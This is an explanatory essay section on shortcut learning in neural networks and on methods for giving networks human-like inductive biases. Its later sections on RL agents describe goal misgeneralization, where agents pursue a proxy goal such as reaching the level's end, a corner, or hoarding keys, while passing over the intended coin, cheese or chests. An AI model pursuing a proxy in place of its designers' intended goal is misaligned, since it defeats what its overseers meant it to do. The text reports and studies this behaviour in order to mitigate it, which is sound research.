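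A cue is also more available if the rule for using it is simple. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a small network whose intended rule has the structure of Type II, like separating red balls and blue cubes from blue balls and red cubes. The data also contain a spurious cue that the network can use without combining it with any other. The paper proves that this cue dominates when its correlation with the answer is as strong as possible.

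How well a cue predicts the answer still matters a great deal. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) describes an experiment that added a shortcut to small photographs of ten kinds of object. A network trained with a correlation of 0.5 between the shortcut and the right answer correctly classified 78% of photographs without the shortcut. Accuracy fell to 75% at a correlation of 0.8, 59% at 0.95, and 10% at 1, which is no better than guessing. The network learned a fair amount about the objects as long as the shortcut sometimes failed.

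### Gradient starvation and blocking

Even when two cues each predict the answer perfectly, a network may learn almost nothing about one of them. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for this. In one experiment, the researchers brightened every picture of a dog and darkened every picture of a cat. The network then used brightness alone, although it could still have learned from whiskers and outlines.

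Each training example usually changes a classifier's weights in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the probability that the network gives to the right answer. When the network is undecided between two answers, P is 0.5. Once learning about colour has raised P to 0.99, each example changes the weights for shape only a fiftieth as much as it did at first.

Suppose a simple network adds up a colour signal of 3 and a shape signal of 1, each multiplied by a weight that starts at zero. Every update changes the colour weight three times as much as the shape weight. Because the colour signal is also three times as large, colour contributes nine times as much to the total. If training stops when the network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99, colour alone would give that answer a probability of 0.98 and shape alone only 0.61. For a red cube whose colour and shape indicate different answers,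 the network would give the answer indicated by colour a probability of about 0.97, although shape was just as good a predictor in training.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves a more general version for two features in a very wide network whose behaviour is close to linear. If the features' learning is linked, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. Hermann and colleagues point out that "strength" here mixes predictivity with availability. In the paper's demonstration, the researchers shifted the training points slightly so that a straight boundary could just separate the two categories. The network then ignored one of the two features, even with longer training. When the researchers penalised large outputs, which stopped the network from becoming very confident from one feature alone, it used both. This supports the explanation, because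 the penalty limits the confidence that removes the error.

Gradient starvation closely parallels blocking, because the cues share one error under the Rescorla-Wagner rule too. But in blocking the experimenter trains one cue first, whereas in gradient starvation both cues are present from the start and the network comes to rely on the one it learns faster. Psychologists call the equivalent effect in animals *overshadowing*.

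Blocking in people also seems to involve learned inattention and some reasoning, whereas gradient starvation requires neither. In the simple network above, the shape weight could start growing again as soon as colour led to errors. Deeper networks can recover less easily, because their early layers may stop passing on a feature that the later layers do not use.

### Texture against shape

The best-known case of shortcut learning is a preference for texture. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and his colleagues reported that networks trained on ImageNet usually classified a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, while people usually called it a cat. Later work found that this preference depended more on how a network was trained than on its design. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) tested three quite different kinds of network on simpler pictures in which several cues were equally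 predictive, and found that all three preferred colour by a wide margin.

A network might neglect shape because it cannot learn shape or because another cue is easier to learn. Jarvers and Neumann (2024), in *Teaching deep networks to see shape*, separated these possibilities using pictures of rectangles. Horizontal rectangles were red or blue and vertical ones were green or magenta, so either colour or shape was enough to sort them. Four widely used networks learned to do this perfectly. But they scored about 50% on grey rectangles, no better than guessing, and followed colour almost every time the cues conflicted. Some networks could not learn from shape even when it was the only cue. Smaller convolutional networks learned shape almost perfectly from grey rectangles but still neglected it when colour was available.

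Jarvers and Neumann traced this to how learning from one picture affects the network's response to others. A weight change made for one red rectangle also changes the response to other red rectangles, which nearly always belong to the same category, so these changes add up. Pictures that shared a shape did not form such consistent groups. When the researchers reduced the overlap between the changes for colour or texture, networks were able to learn shape.

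The claim that networks depend on texture now looks too strong. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* describes an experiment that removed one kind of information at a time, so neither networks nor people had to choose between conflicting cues. A standard network, ResNet-50, kept 80% of its normal accuracy when the researchers smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they shuffled small patches of the picture, which destroys local shape. Twenty people kept 76% of their normal accuracy after the same shuffling. A ResNet-50 trained with more modern methods kept 62%, so much of the gap came from training. The cues networks rely on also vary by field, with networks for medical images relying more on colour and networks for satellite images relying more on texture.

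### Timing and order

If learning one cue early can hinder learning another later, the order of training should matter. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* by laying textures over photographs of ten kinds of object. Each kind had its own texture, and the researchers varied how often the texture matched the object early in training. They then trained the networks further on pictures where texture was a strong cue. The table shows how the networks classified pictures in which object and texture conflicted, averaged over two network designs.

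| Early match between texture and object | Before further training | After one pass through the new pictures | After 48 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 31% object, 7% texture | 5% object, 83% texture | 0% object, 100% texture |
| 50% | 15% object, 56% texture | 1% object, 98% texture | 0% object, 100% texture |
| 75% | 9% object, 75% texture | 0% object, 99% texture | 0% object, 100% texture |
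| 100% | 0% object, 100% texture | 0% object, 100% texture | 0% object, 100% texture |

Making texture unreliable at the start of training kept the networks from depending on it, but one pass through the new pictures removed most of the benefit. Degrading the early pictures did not help if texture still predicted the answer.

Early learning may still protect a network from relying on a texture that becomes useful later. These networks recognised only 31% of the objects before the texture became useful, so they had plenty of error left to reduce, and the Rescorla-Wagner rule would also predict fast learning about texture then. In an easier task with handwritten digits, a small network first saw textures that matched the digit only a quarter of the time. After further training, it still followed the digit's shape in 95% of conflicts between shape and texture.

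What a network learns first can also affect its internal activity in ways that don't show in its answers. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report two unrelated features: the value of a single input, and whether the sum of four inputs was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but the first, easier feature accounted for much more of the variation in their internal activity. Teaching the harder feature first narrowed this gap but did not close it.

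Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, compared how training order affects people and neural networks. They taught 207 people to sort eight cartoon bugs. One feature gave the right answer for six of the bugs, and the other two were exceptions. For each person, they trained a small network on the same 240 trials. The exceptions became more common during training in one group, became less common in another, and appeared at a steady rate in the third.

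| Exceptions during training | People who learned the rule and exceptions | Networks that did | People who used only the rule | Networks that did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Became more common | 65% | 51% | 22% | 19% |
| Steady rate | 44% | 41% | 30% | 40% |
| Became less common | 19% | 29% | 57% | 58% |

People and networks both tended to learn the simple rule first, and for a while both did worse than chance on the exceptions. The networks resembled people partly because Rubruck and colleagues chose the networks' learning rate and internal noise to match people's average accuracy. But in 34 of the 35 settings they tried, the networks learned the exceptions better when the exceptions were introduced later. The networks also received each feature as a separate number, so they did not have to discover the features themselves.

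People who saw the exceptions later also did better on the other six bugs, whereas networks that saw them later did slightly worse. This disadvantage disappeared when the researchers ended every network's training with the same mixture of bugs, which suggests that recent examples had overwritten some of what the networks had learned.

Rubruck and colleagues think that simple tasks lead a learner to discard dimensions, which are then hard to recover. After networks practised a one-feature rule, their internal activity varied along only about one dimension (1.09 on the researchers' measure), compared with nearly three (2.93) after a rule that combined two features. Meeting exceptions later helped the one-feature networks more, and the same was true in an experiment with 1,027 people. This extra benefit disappeared when the researchers stopped the networks' internal layer from changing, which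 is good evidence for the explanation in networks. In people, the researchers could only infer discarded dimensions from choices and response times.

### A colour channel settled by chance

In the maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents trained to reach a yellow line later went to a yellow gem instead of a red line, which looked like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze to find the source of this preference.

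The researchers first trained 100 agents that differed only in the *random seed*, the number that determines a network's starting weights and the mazes it trains on. Most also preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line.

The agents receive each picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line in either the red or the green grid. Against a black background, the objects appear as follows.

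| Object | Red grid | Green grid |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line, the goal in training | visible | visible |
| Yellow gem | visible | visible |
| Red line | visible | invisible |
| Green line | invisible | visible |

An agent that relies on the green grid can see the yellow gem but not the red line, so it goes to the gem. Given the gem and a green line, it can see both and may prefer the line. Nothing in training favours one grid over the other. When 100 new agents with black backgrounds had to choose between a red and a green line, roughly equal numbers preferred each, and many had no strong preference. Retraining an agent with a different random seed could therefore reverse its apparent goal without changing its training performance.

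The colour grids only partly explain the agents' preferences. An agent's preference between red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference between the gem and a red line, less than Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected. They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line. Only one competently and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, so tests on a few agents would probably have missed it.

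### The Rescorla-Wagner rule inside a prompt

Language models can also learn associations from the text of a prompt without changing their weights. They do this through attention, which uses earlier items in the prompt to interpret the current one and has little to do with attention in the psychological sense. Most models use *softmax attention*, which compares the current item with every earlier one. *Linear attention* instead keeps a running table of associations.

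Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, shows that one kind of linear attention updates this table by the Rescorla-Wagner rule. If *S* is the table, *k* is a row of numbers representing a cue and *v* is a row representing its outcome, the change on each step is

ΔS = β · kᵀ(v − kS)

where β is the learning rate and kᵀ is *k* written as a column. The product kS is what the table predicts for the cue, so the expression in brackets is the prediction error. The two rules match term for term. Several other kinds of linear attention simply add kᵀv, with no error, so a cue learned earlier cannot block a new one.

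Qiao measures blocking by comparing the response to a blocked cue with the response to the same cue when the earlier training used something unrelated. The blocking index is 1 minus the first response divided by the second. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, it equals

1 − (1 − a)^p

where *a* is the learning rate and *p* is the number of earlier trials with the first cue alone. If *a* is 0.2 and *p* is 8, the index is 0.83, so the blocked cue has only 17% of the strength it would otherwise have had. More trials with both cues together do not change this. The formula assumes that the pair of cues is simply the sum of its parts.

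Trained models might not behave this way, because training could have hidden the effect. Qiao trained small models to recall pairs of items and then gave them a blocking procedure that was not in their training. In the test, the cue appeared with another cue that predicted a different outcome. A higher score means more competition between cues.

| Kind of attention | Uses prediction error | Score |
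|---|---|---|
| Rescorla-Wagner rule | yes | 0.10 |
| Qiao's variant, with faster learning about cues that have had surprising outcomes | yes | 0.12 |
| Simple addition | no | 0.02 |
| Addition with gradual forgetting | no | 0.04 |
| Addition with a limit on growth (Oja's rule) | no | 0.04 |
| Softmax | no exact equivalent | 0.01 |

Only the two kinds that use prediction error showed clear competition. Their scores were far below what the formula gives for the bare rule, although the two measures are not directly comparable. Qiao's variant resembles theories in which learners adjust how much attention they give each cue, but it did not improve accuracy, even in a task designed to favor it.

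With softmax attention, the response to a new cue fell almost exponentially as the cue became less similar to the learned one, in line with Shepard's law, unless one stored item dominated the response. With simple linear attention, it fell linearly. Softmax attention, the usual kind, therefore resembles people in its generalisation gradient but not in blocking.

The equivalence with the Rescorla-Wagner rule applies only to learning within a prompt. Gradient starvation is the closer comparison for the training of a model's weights.

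### How networks differ from people

A cue that is easy for a network to learn may be hard for a person. In *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, Qiu and Leong (2026) taught new categories to 24 children aged five to seven and to a convolutional network. Each learner saw six pairs of objects, with labels for one, three or all six pairs. The table shows average scores when the pairs made the relevant feature easy to isolate.

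| Feature that defined the category | Children, one pair labelled | Network, one pair labelled | Children, all pairs labelled | Network, all pairs labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 69% | 91% | 100% | 90% |
| Shape | 100% | 53% | 96% | 80% |
| Pattern | 100% | 68% | 100% | 90% |

Shape was easy for the children and hardest for the network, while size was the reverse. When the pairs also differed in irrelevant ways, the children scored 48% to 62% on size and the network scored 100%. The network went through its training data 200 times while the children saw each pair once, so the order of difficulty is more informative than the exact scores.

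Networks can also use cues that people would not consider. People looking at a yellow line don't see separate red and green versions of it, but that distinction determined where many of the maze agents went.

People seem more likely than networks to settle on a single cue. *Neural correlates of learned categorical perception of visual stimuli with local features* (2025) reports a study in which people learned to sort fish by features that varied together. However many useful features there were, everyone reported using only one, though not always the same one. Networks sometimes rely on one cue just as heavily (as they did with coloured rectangles), but many of the maze agents appear to have used both colour grids.

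People and networks differ most clearly in how they respond to a more reliable cue. In experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, people mostly kept using shape when another feature was more reliable, while networks switched to that feature. In experiments by Park and colleagues, after one pass through new pictures, networks relied on texture instead of most of what they had learned about objects. Rubruck and colleagues showed that networks can have trouble relearning discarded features, but so far networks have not shown a preference for shape that persists after training on a more reliable cue.

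## The case that machines can acquire human biases

A network's preferences among cues depend heavily on its training, so researchers have looked for training that would make those preferences more like people's. They hope such a network would generalize as people intend, even when its training examples are ambiguous.

The strongest argument that machines can acquire human biases is that sharing these biases helps a learner understand what people mean by their examples. Someone who chooses examples usually has one rule in mind and may not notice the others that fit. Suppose that 80% of the people who use red balls as examples of what is rewarded mean "round" and 20% mean "red". A learner that always chooses "round" understands 80% of these people, and one that always chooses "red" understands only 20%. The learner only has to share the preference of whoever chose the examples, even if shape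 is no better a guide to the world than colour.

### Matching people's similarity judgements

In the Generalized Context Model, a learner extends what it knows to similar objects. A network whose measure of similarity matches people's should therefore extend a new label much as they would. Researchers call this match *representational alignment*. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) analyse it in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, using questions of the form "Is this object more like A or B?"

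In their analysis, a teacher describes a new object to a student by answering such questions. If the student's own similarity judgements differ from the teacher's with probability ε, each answer gives the student

C = 1 + ε · log₂ ε + (1 − ε) · log₂ (1 − ε)

bits of information. The student then needs about 1/C times as many answers as a student who always agrees with the teacher.

| How often the student disagrees | Answers needed, compared with full agreement |
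|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 10% | 1.9 times as many |
| 30% | 8.4 times as many |
| 50% | no number is enough |
| 70% | 8.4 times as many |
| 90% | 1.9 times as many |

A student who knows that they nearly always disagree can reverse every answer, so learning should be slowest in the middle of the range.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths found this pattern in 491 image networks. They compared the networks' similarity judgements with more than 425,000 judgements from 1,200 people, then taught the networks new categories from 1 to 80 examples each. The five networks most aligned with people did best at every number of examples. They also did best on photographs that most networks misclassify. On one measure of alignment, the five most aligned networks classified 60% of these photographs correctly, compared with 10% for the five nearest average alignment and 31% for the five least aligned.

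These are correlations, and the networks differed in many other ways. One family of networks had very low alignment but learned well from few examples. The networks in the middle group were near the average, so they don't necessarily disagree with people half the time, as the theory's worst case does. Alignment accounted for about 20% of the variation in learning from a single example. It mattered less for pictures of clothing and least for handwritten digits, which look very different from the pictures used to measure alignment.

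A stronger test is to change a network's alignment with humans and see whether it generalizes better. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) did this in three steps.

1. They took a large network trained on images and captions, and adjusted its internal representations so that it would choose the odd one out of three objects as people do. They also matched how uncertain people were. Agreement with people rose from 44% to 62%, close to the 67% that people's disagreements with one another allow.
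2. They used this network as a teacher to answer ten million similar questions about photographs.
3. They trained other networks to reproduce the teacher's answers, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

They then collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people. The table gives the results for one standard image network. Its third column shows what happened when the teacher had not first learned from people.

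| Photographs shown | Before | After copying a teacher without human data | After the full method | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 36% | 56% | 68% | 62% |
| All from one category | 46% | 57% | 60% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 89% | 92% | 94% | 89% |

The scores count matches with the majority's answer, so a network can score higher than the rate at which individuals agree with each other. Much of this network's improvement came from copying a better network, the teacher. But when another network copied the teacher without human data, its score on the first kind of question fell from 57% to 49%. With the full method it rose to 69%, so the human judgements made a real difference.

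The new representations relied less on superficial resemblance. The standard network had placed lizards close to plants and fruit with similar textures, colours or backgrounds, and the training moved them closer to other animals. A network that groups pictures this way should be less likely to rely on a spurious background.

The networks also generalised better. When they learned each category from one labelled photograph, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. They became better at recognising dogs of breeds missing from the training pictures, and their accuracy rose by an average of 5.6 percentage points on photographs that most networks misclassify. However, some networks became slightly worse at classifying corrupted photographs and artistic pictures.

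The main objection is that further training could undo these gains. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested generalization by keeping the networks' weights fixed and training only a simple classifier on top. This preserves the representations, but the classifier may still learn to rely on a different cue. Malhotra and colleagues found that training only the last layer was enough to switch a network from shape to a more reliable feature. A possible remedy is to keep training the network on odd-one-out questions while it learns the new task, penalizing it when its answers depart from people's. Researchers could test this by training an aligned network on new categories where texture is the more reliable cue, then showing it images where texture and shape conflict.

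### Learning from descriptions and explanations

General similarity judgements do not show which feature matters in a particular task, but an explanation can. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021), Lampinen, Roy and colleagues trained agents in simulated rooms to find the odd one out among several objects. During training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture at once. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and another in texture, so each agent's choice showed which feature it used.

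Some agents also had to predict a sentence that explained the task in terms of one dimension. These agents chose by the explained dimension more than 85% of the time, while agents without explanations favoured colour, even though the rewards had been the same for all agents. Each condition had only three training runs, but the test put the cues in direct conflict, and the agents did not need explanations during it.

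Predicting explanations probably helps because the agent uses the same internal memory to make predictions and choose actions. To predict "triangle", an agent has to represent shape in a form it can easily use, which makes shape more available when it chooses objects. In related tasks, agents that only received explanations as input did not benefit, since they could ignore them. Explanations unrelated to the objects in the room didn't help either.

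Explanations also helped agents learn to look for evidence. In another task, only one feature of the objects (colour, shape or texture) determined the reward in each episode, and the agents had to find out which. In the first three trials, they could use a "magic wand" to change any of these features and test which one mattered. A correct choice in the fourth trial earned ten times as much as one in an earlier trial. Only the agents given explanations learned to experiment and then choose correctly.

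One could object that these agents did not acquire a human bias, because the explanations specified which dimension mattered. An explanation about the wrong dimension would presumably have misled them just as effectively, so this method depends on someone who already knows which cue is spurious.

Descriptions can also convey a bias without naming the answer, as Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) found in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases in machines*. They used boards of 16 tiles, each red or white. To find out which patterns people expect, they hid one tile at a time and asked people to guess its colour, telling them to assume that a very simple rule had produced the board. Each guess became part of the board for the next person. After many guesses, the most frequent boards reflected people's expectations. They also trained a network to guess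 hidden tiles on these boards, then used its guesses to generate control boards with similar statistics.

People and agents had to uncover the red tiles on a hidden board while avoiding white ones. People did better on boards that came from human guesses than on control boards. A standard agent did better on the control boards, even though it had trained only on boards that came from human guesses.

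Kumar and colleagues then made agents predict a numerical summary of a written description of each board while they played. The training minimised

task loss + c × error in predicting the description

where *c* sets how much the descriptions count. With descriptions that people had written, agents improved on the human boards and got worse on the control boards, so their strengths and weaknesses became more like people's. Descriptions that merely listed the position of every red tile did not produce this pattern. They contained all the information needed to draw the board, but lacked concepts such as "a U shape". The human bias therefore seems to come from the concepts people use to shorten a description. Short computer programs that reused learned subroutines had a similar effect.

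The result on the control boards supports the objection that human biases help only with tasks people find natural. This matters little when people set the task, because they will usually intend a rule they find natural. The objection is more serious when the answer depends on something people understand poorly. Sucholutsky and Griffiths give protein folding and drug design as examples, where a network needs assumptions that fit physics or chemistry.

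### Practising on tasks drawn from a prior

In the Bayesian account, a learner's bias is a prior over hypotheses. A network has no list of hypotheses, but it can acquire something like a prior by training on many small tasks, a process researchers call *distilling* the prior.

1. The researchers draw a rule from the prior, such as "red", and label some objects with it.
2. The network learns from a few of these objects, beginning from its current starting weights.
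3. The researchers test it on other objects, then change the starting weights so that the same amount of learning would have worked better.

After many practice tasks, the network's starting weights let it quickly learn the kinds of rule that were common in those tasks. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024) applies this method to category learning, using a small network and 10,000 practice tasks. It compares the trained network with people on logical categories, including the six types that Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins introduced.

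The method can also produce a bias that remains useful after training on ordinary data. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, distilled a Bayesian model's biases into a network that then learned from English text. Like the Bayesian model, the network could learn formal language patterns from a few examples. It also learned some English syntax, and did better than a standard network on recursion (phrases inside phrases of the same kind) and priming (the influence of recent sentences on later ones). This is some evidence that a distilled bias can survive further training, though training on English may have kept reinforcing it. Malhotra and colleagues gave their networks a harder test, using new pictures that favoured a different cue.

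To make a network choose "round" over the equally simple "red", the practice tasks would have to favour shape. If they used "round" nine times as often as "red", a network that learned this prior perfectly would favour "round" by 9 to 1 after seeing only red balls. The researchers would still have to decide how strongly to favour shape, but they could estimate this from people's judgements. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) describes a way to do this. The system writes its hypotheses as sentences, then translates them into code to check them against the examples. A small network, added to a pretrained language model, learns from people's judgements what prior probability to give each sentence.

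A distilled network may make the same choices as a Bayesian model for a different reason. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (2026) cites a work whose title, *Meta-learning neural mechanisms rather than Bayesian priors*, names an alternative. The network might have acquired a useful mechanism, such as a way of counting, instead of a general preference for simple rules. New tasks would show the difference, because a network with a counting mechanism should learn rules about number easily even when they are complicated, but might have no advantage with simple rules of other kinds.

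### Choosing dimensions explicitly

Designers can also make the choice of dimensions a separate step in the program. *Human-inspired, Task-Dimension-Guided Exploration for Efficient Learning in High Dimensions* (Zhu, An and Ji, 2026) describes such a program, based on an experiment in which people worked out a customer's taste in food. Only two of the foods' dimensions affected the reward. People typically tried several combinations on one dimension before moving to another, and those who did this more often were more likely to get a full score.

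The program recommends films, music or beauty products. It first groups descriptive tags into dimensions by meaning. For each recommendation, it selects a few promising dimensions, then promising tags within them, and then an item with at least one of those tags. The user's rating changes the program's estimates for the item, the selected tags that the item has, and the dimensions those tags belong to. A rating for one film therefore affects how the program ranks other films with the same tags.

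Zhu and colleagues measured *regret*, the total difference in expected reward between the best items and the recommended ones. The table shows regret after 10,000 recommendations with two ways of estimating rewards, and lower numbers are better.

| Items | Neural network alone | Network with dimension selection | Linear model alone | Linear model with dimension selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 2,418 | 1,669 | 2,300 | 1,573 |
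| Music | 2,233 | 1,961 | 2,438 | 2,453 |
| Beauty products | 1,246 | 1,170 | 1,314 | 1,304 |

Choosing dimensions helped the neural network with every kind of item, but it reliably helped the linear model only with films. When the researchers grouped the films themselves instead of their tags, the network's regret was 2,224, so most of the benefit came from using descriptive features.

A list of dimensions made from tags also prevents a program from using cues that no person would consider, such as the single colour grid that many maze agents relied on. But it doesn't help the program separate two cues that always appear together. Suppose that every film a user has rated highly is both a thriller and from the 1980s. If the program has selected both tags, both get credit for every high rating, but if it has selected only "thriller", that tag gets all the credit, whether or not it is the reason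 the user liked the films. The program also sees ratings only for items it recommends, so it could fall into a learning trap. Its allowance for uncertainty reduces this risk by leading it to try dimensions it knows little about.

The program's behaviour looked somewhat human. With new users, it often stayed with one dimension for two to five recommendations in a row, while the standard program usually switched after one. Zhu and colleagues do not claim that the program works the way people do.

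### Learning from human text and images

Networks may also pick up human biases without any special method. People mostly write about the features that matter to them, so large collections of text and captioned images are a good record of those features for a network to learn from. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 language model that can also interpret images, on odd-one-out questions. It matched the majority's choice 61% of the time when the three photographs came from different categories, 61% when they all came from one category, and 90% when two shared a category. These rates are close to those at which people agree with each other, and the first two are well above the standard image network's original scores. Broad training had therefore brought Gemini close to human similarity judgements, although the networks trained on those judgements still did better with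 three different categories.

People and language models can make similar judgements but still choose differently between cues. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) gave both groups the same sentences to label, each with two features that could determine the label. "The duck is in the canyon", for instance, mentions both an animal and an outdoor place. They showed one example of each label, then asked for the label of a third sentence. When the instructions named the relevant feature, people were perfect on five of the six tasks, and the best models came close. Without that instruction, both people and the better models mostly scored around 50%, the score expected from guessing.

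People and the models differed clearly in one case. When the relevant feature was whether the sentence contained a negation, people were right every time, even without being told. They apparently found "may not" more noticeable than the other feature, the presence of a proper name. That preference could have led them to the wrong answer if the name had been the intended feature. The models showed no such preference.

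In another test, people and models labelled 20 sentences in a row and learned the right answer after each one, so the examples gradually showed which feature mattered. The best model did better than people, but only with both very large size and training on human feedback. These models date from 2022, and today's are far more capable. But a higher score alone would not show that a model has human biases, because the best 2022 model beat people without sharing their preference for negation.

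Tamkin and colleagues then took a large model that had not learned from human feedback and trained it on just 272 sets of ambiguous examples. The sets covered four of the six features, and the test used the other two. The model matched the best feedback-trained model overall and did better than it over the first eight examples. Similar training on unambiguous examples didn't improve the model. The model had evidently learned something general about using examples to choose between two features. That skill doesn't require a human bias. The study's ideal learner, which had no preference between the features, guessed until the examples showed which one mattered, and it outscored both the people and the models.

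## The case for more evidence instead of better biases

A learner with no preference between two cues can still learn the right one if its examples separate them, and in CoinRun it took few such examples. Langosco and colleagues trained agents that differed in how often the coin lay in a random place instead of at the right-hand end. When the coin was moved in just 2% of training levels, agents ran past it to the end far less often, and moving it in more levels reduced this further. Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level, and their agent learned to collect coins anywhere in a level.

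Small variations in training are not always enough to teach an agent the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze game to reach cheese that always lay in the upper right corner, and the agents learned to go to the corner. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, agents still used the location as a substitute for the cheese until the region was quite large.

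Distinguishing cases can also solve a problem that better biases can't. Suppose one designer wants an agent that collects coins, another wants an agent that reaches the end of the level, and both train on levels where the coin lies at the end. Their training data are identical, so the same training method gives both of them the same kind of agent, which will be wrong for one of them. Changing the method's bias only changes which designer gets the wrong agent. Adding one level with the coin in the middle, and a reward that reflects what the designer wants, distinguishes the two goals. However, a rare level may affect training too little to change what the agent learns.

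### Training on the levels with the most regret

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises an agent's average return, the total reward it collects in a level, with later rewards usually counting slightly less. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proposes minimising the agent's worst *regret* instead. Regret is the gap between the best return anyone could achieve in a level and the return the agent actually achieves:

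G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here π is the agent's policy (its way of choosing actions), θ is the level, V is the expected return, and the maximum is over every possible policy π′. *Minimax regret* means choosing the policy that minimizes the largest regret across all levels.

Suppose there are 1,000 levels, and only one has the coin in the middle. Getting the coin gives a reward of 1. One policy always runs right and never fails at it. The other goes for the coin but dies on the way 1% of the time.

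| | "Run right" | "Get the coin" |
|---|---|---|
| Return in each of the 999 ordinary levels | 1 | 0.99 |
| Return in the rare level | 0 | 0.99 |
| Average return | 0.999 | 0.99 |
| Largest regret | 1 | 0.01 |

"Run right" has the higher average return, because the rare level lowers its average by only a thousandth of a point. "Get the coin" does much better on minimax regret. If half the training levels were copies of the rare one, "get the coin" would also have the higher average return, at 0.99 to 0.5. Training methods based on regret work by changing the mixture of levels in this way.

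1. The agent plays newly generated levels, and the training program estimates its regret in each.
2. The program stores the levels with the highest regret.
3. The agent trains on stored levels. As it improves, their regret falls and other levels replace them.
4. In a more advanced version, the program also makes small random changes to stored levels and keeps the new ones if their regret is high.

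Looking for the levels with the lowest return would not work. If walls surround the coin, every policy earns 0, so the level has the lowest possible return but no regret. In a maze experiment with this method, for most training mixtures, about 80% of the stored levels were impossible, and the agents failed to learn even ordinary levels.

The paper proves two results about policies trained to within a small distance ε of the best possible score, when returns range from 0 to 1. If distinguishing levels make up no more than a share ε of training, a policy that fully pursues the proxy goal can still come within ε of the best average return. In the example, "run right" does so if ε is 0.01. Under minimax regret, a policy within ε of the best score also comes within ε of the best possible return on any later mixture of the same levels, whatever the learner's inductive bias.

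The experiments used three kinds of maze. In one, the cheese usually lay in a corner. In another, it usually lay on a dish. In the third, the agent earned rewards for opening chests but could learn to hoard the keys. Under ordinary training, agents learned the proxy goal unless distinguishing levels made up about 10% of levels in the corner and chest mazes, or 1% in the dish maze. In the corner maze, every regret-based method did well at 1%. The most advanced method, which edited levels and used the best possible return in each, did well in all three mazes even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. Even after 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training in the dish maze, agents resisted the proxy goal less well than they did after 200 million steps with most regret-based methods.

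One experiment compared the effects of evidence and bias. The researchers made the dish more prominent by repeating its position in the network's input. With more copies, agents given ordinary training were much more likely to learn to go to the dish, while regret-based training worked about as well as before. The agents' bias mattered less when training concentrated on the cases where it led them wrong.

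In practice, nobody knows the best possible return in most levels, so the researchers also tested an estimate based on the highest return the agent had earned in a level. If the agent has never done well there, this estimate makes its regret look small. When it used this estimate, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training in the maze with keys and chests. The problem resembles a learning trap, in which people never see the outcomes that would correct them.

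The method also rests on two assumptions. The first is that the training program can generate levels that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one. When the original levels included none, agents learned the proxy goal if the edits could not move the cheese, but training succeeded if they could. Designers don't have to guess the proxy goal in advance, but their level generator has to vary the feature that separates it from the intended goal.

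The second assumption is that the reward is correct in those levels. This is easy to ensure in a maze, where a program can check whether the mouse reached the cheese. Elsewhere, the reward may come from a formula that someone wrote with ordinary cases in mind, or from people who have never thought about the rare ones. Minimax regret would then concentrate training on the cases where the reward is most likely to be wrong.

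### Keeping several hypotheses

Designers often have examples of the new situations but not the right answers for them. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses such examples to find where the training data are ambiguous. Its method, DivDis, trains a network with two or more outputs, called heads. Training requires every head to classify the labelled pictures correctly, but penalises heads whose answers on unlabelled pictures from the new situation are statistically related. A person then labels a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the program keeps the head that gets these right.

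The penalty applies whenever two heads' answers are related, even if they always disagree, because a head that always contradicts another relies on the same cue. Suppose the unlabelled objects are red balls, red cubes, blue balls and blue cubes in equal numbers. A head that detects "red" and a head that detects "round" agree on half of them, but one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's, so the penalty is zero.

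Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on pictures of birds. In training, waterbirds always appeared over water and landbirds over land. On the hardest of the four combinations of bird and background, DivDis reached 82% accuracy, while choosing the better of two independently trained networks gave only 36%, apparently because both had learned to use the background. DivDis also did better with four labelled pictures from the new situation than two other methods did with 128.

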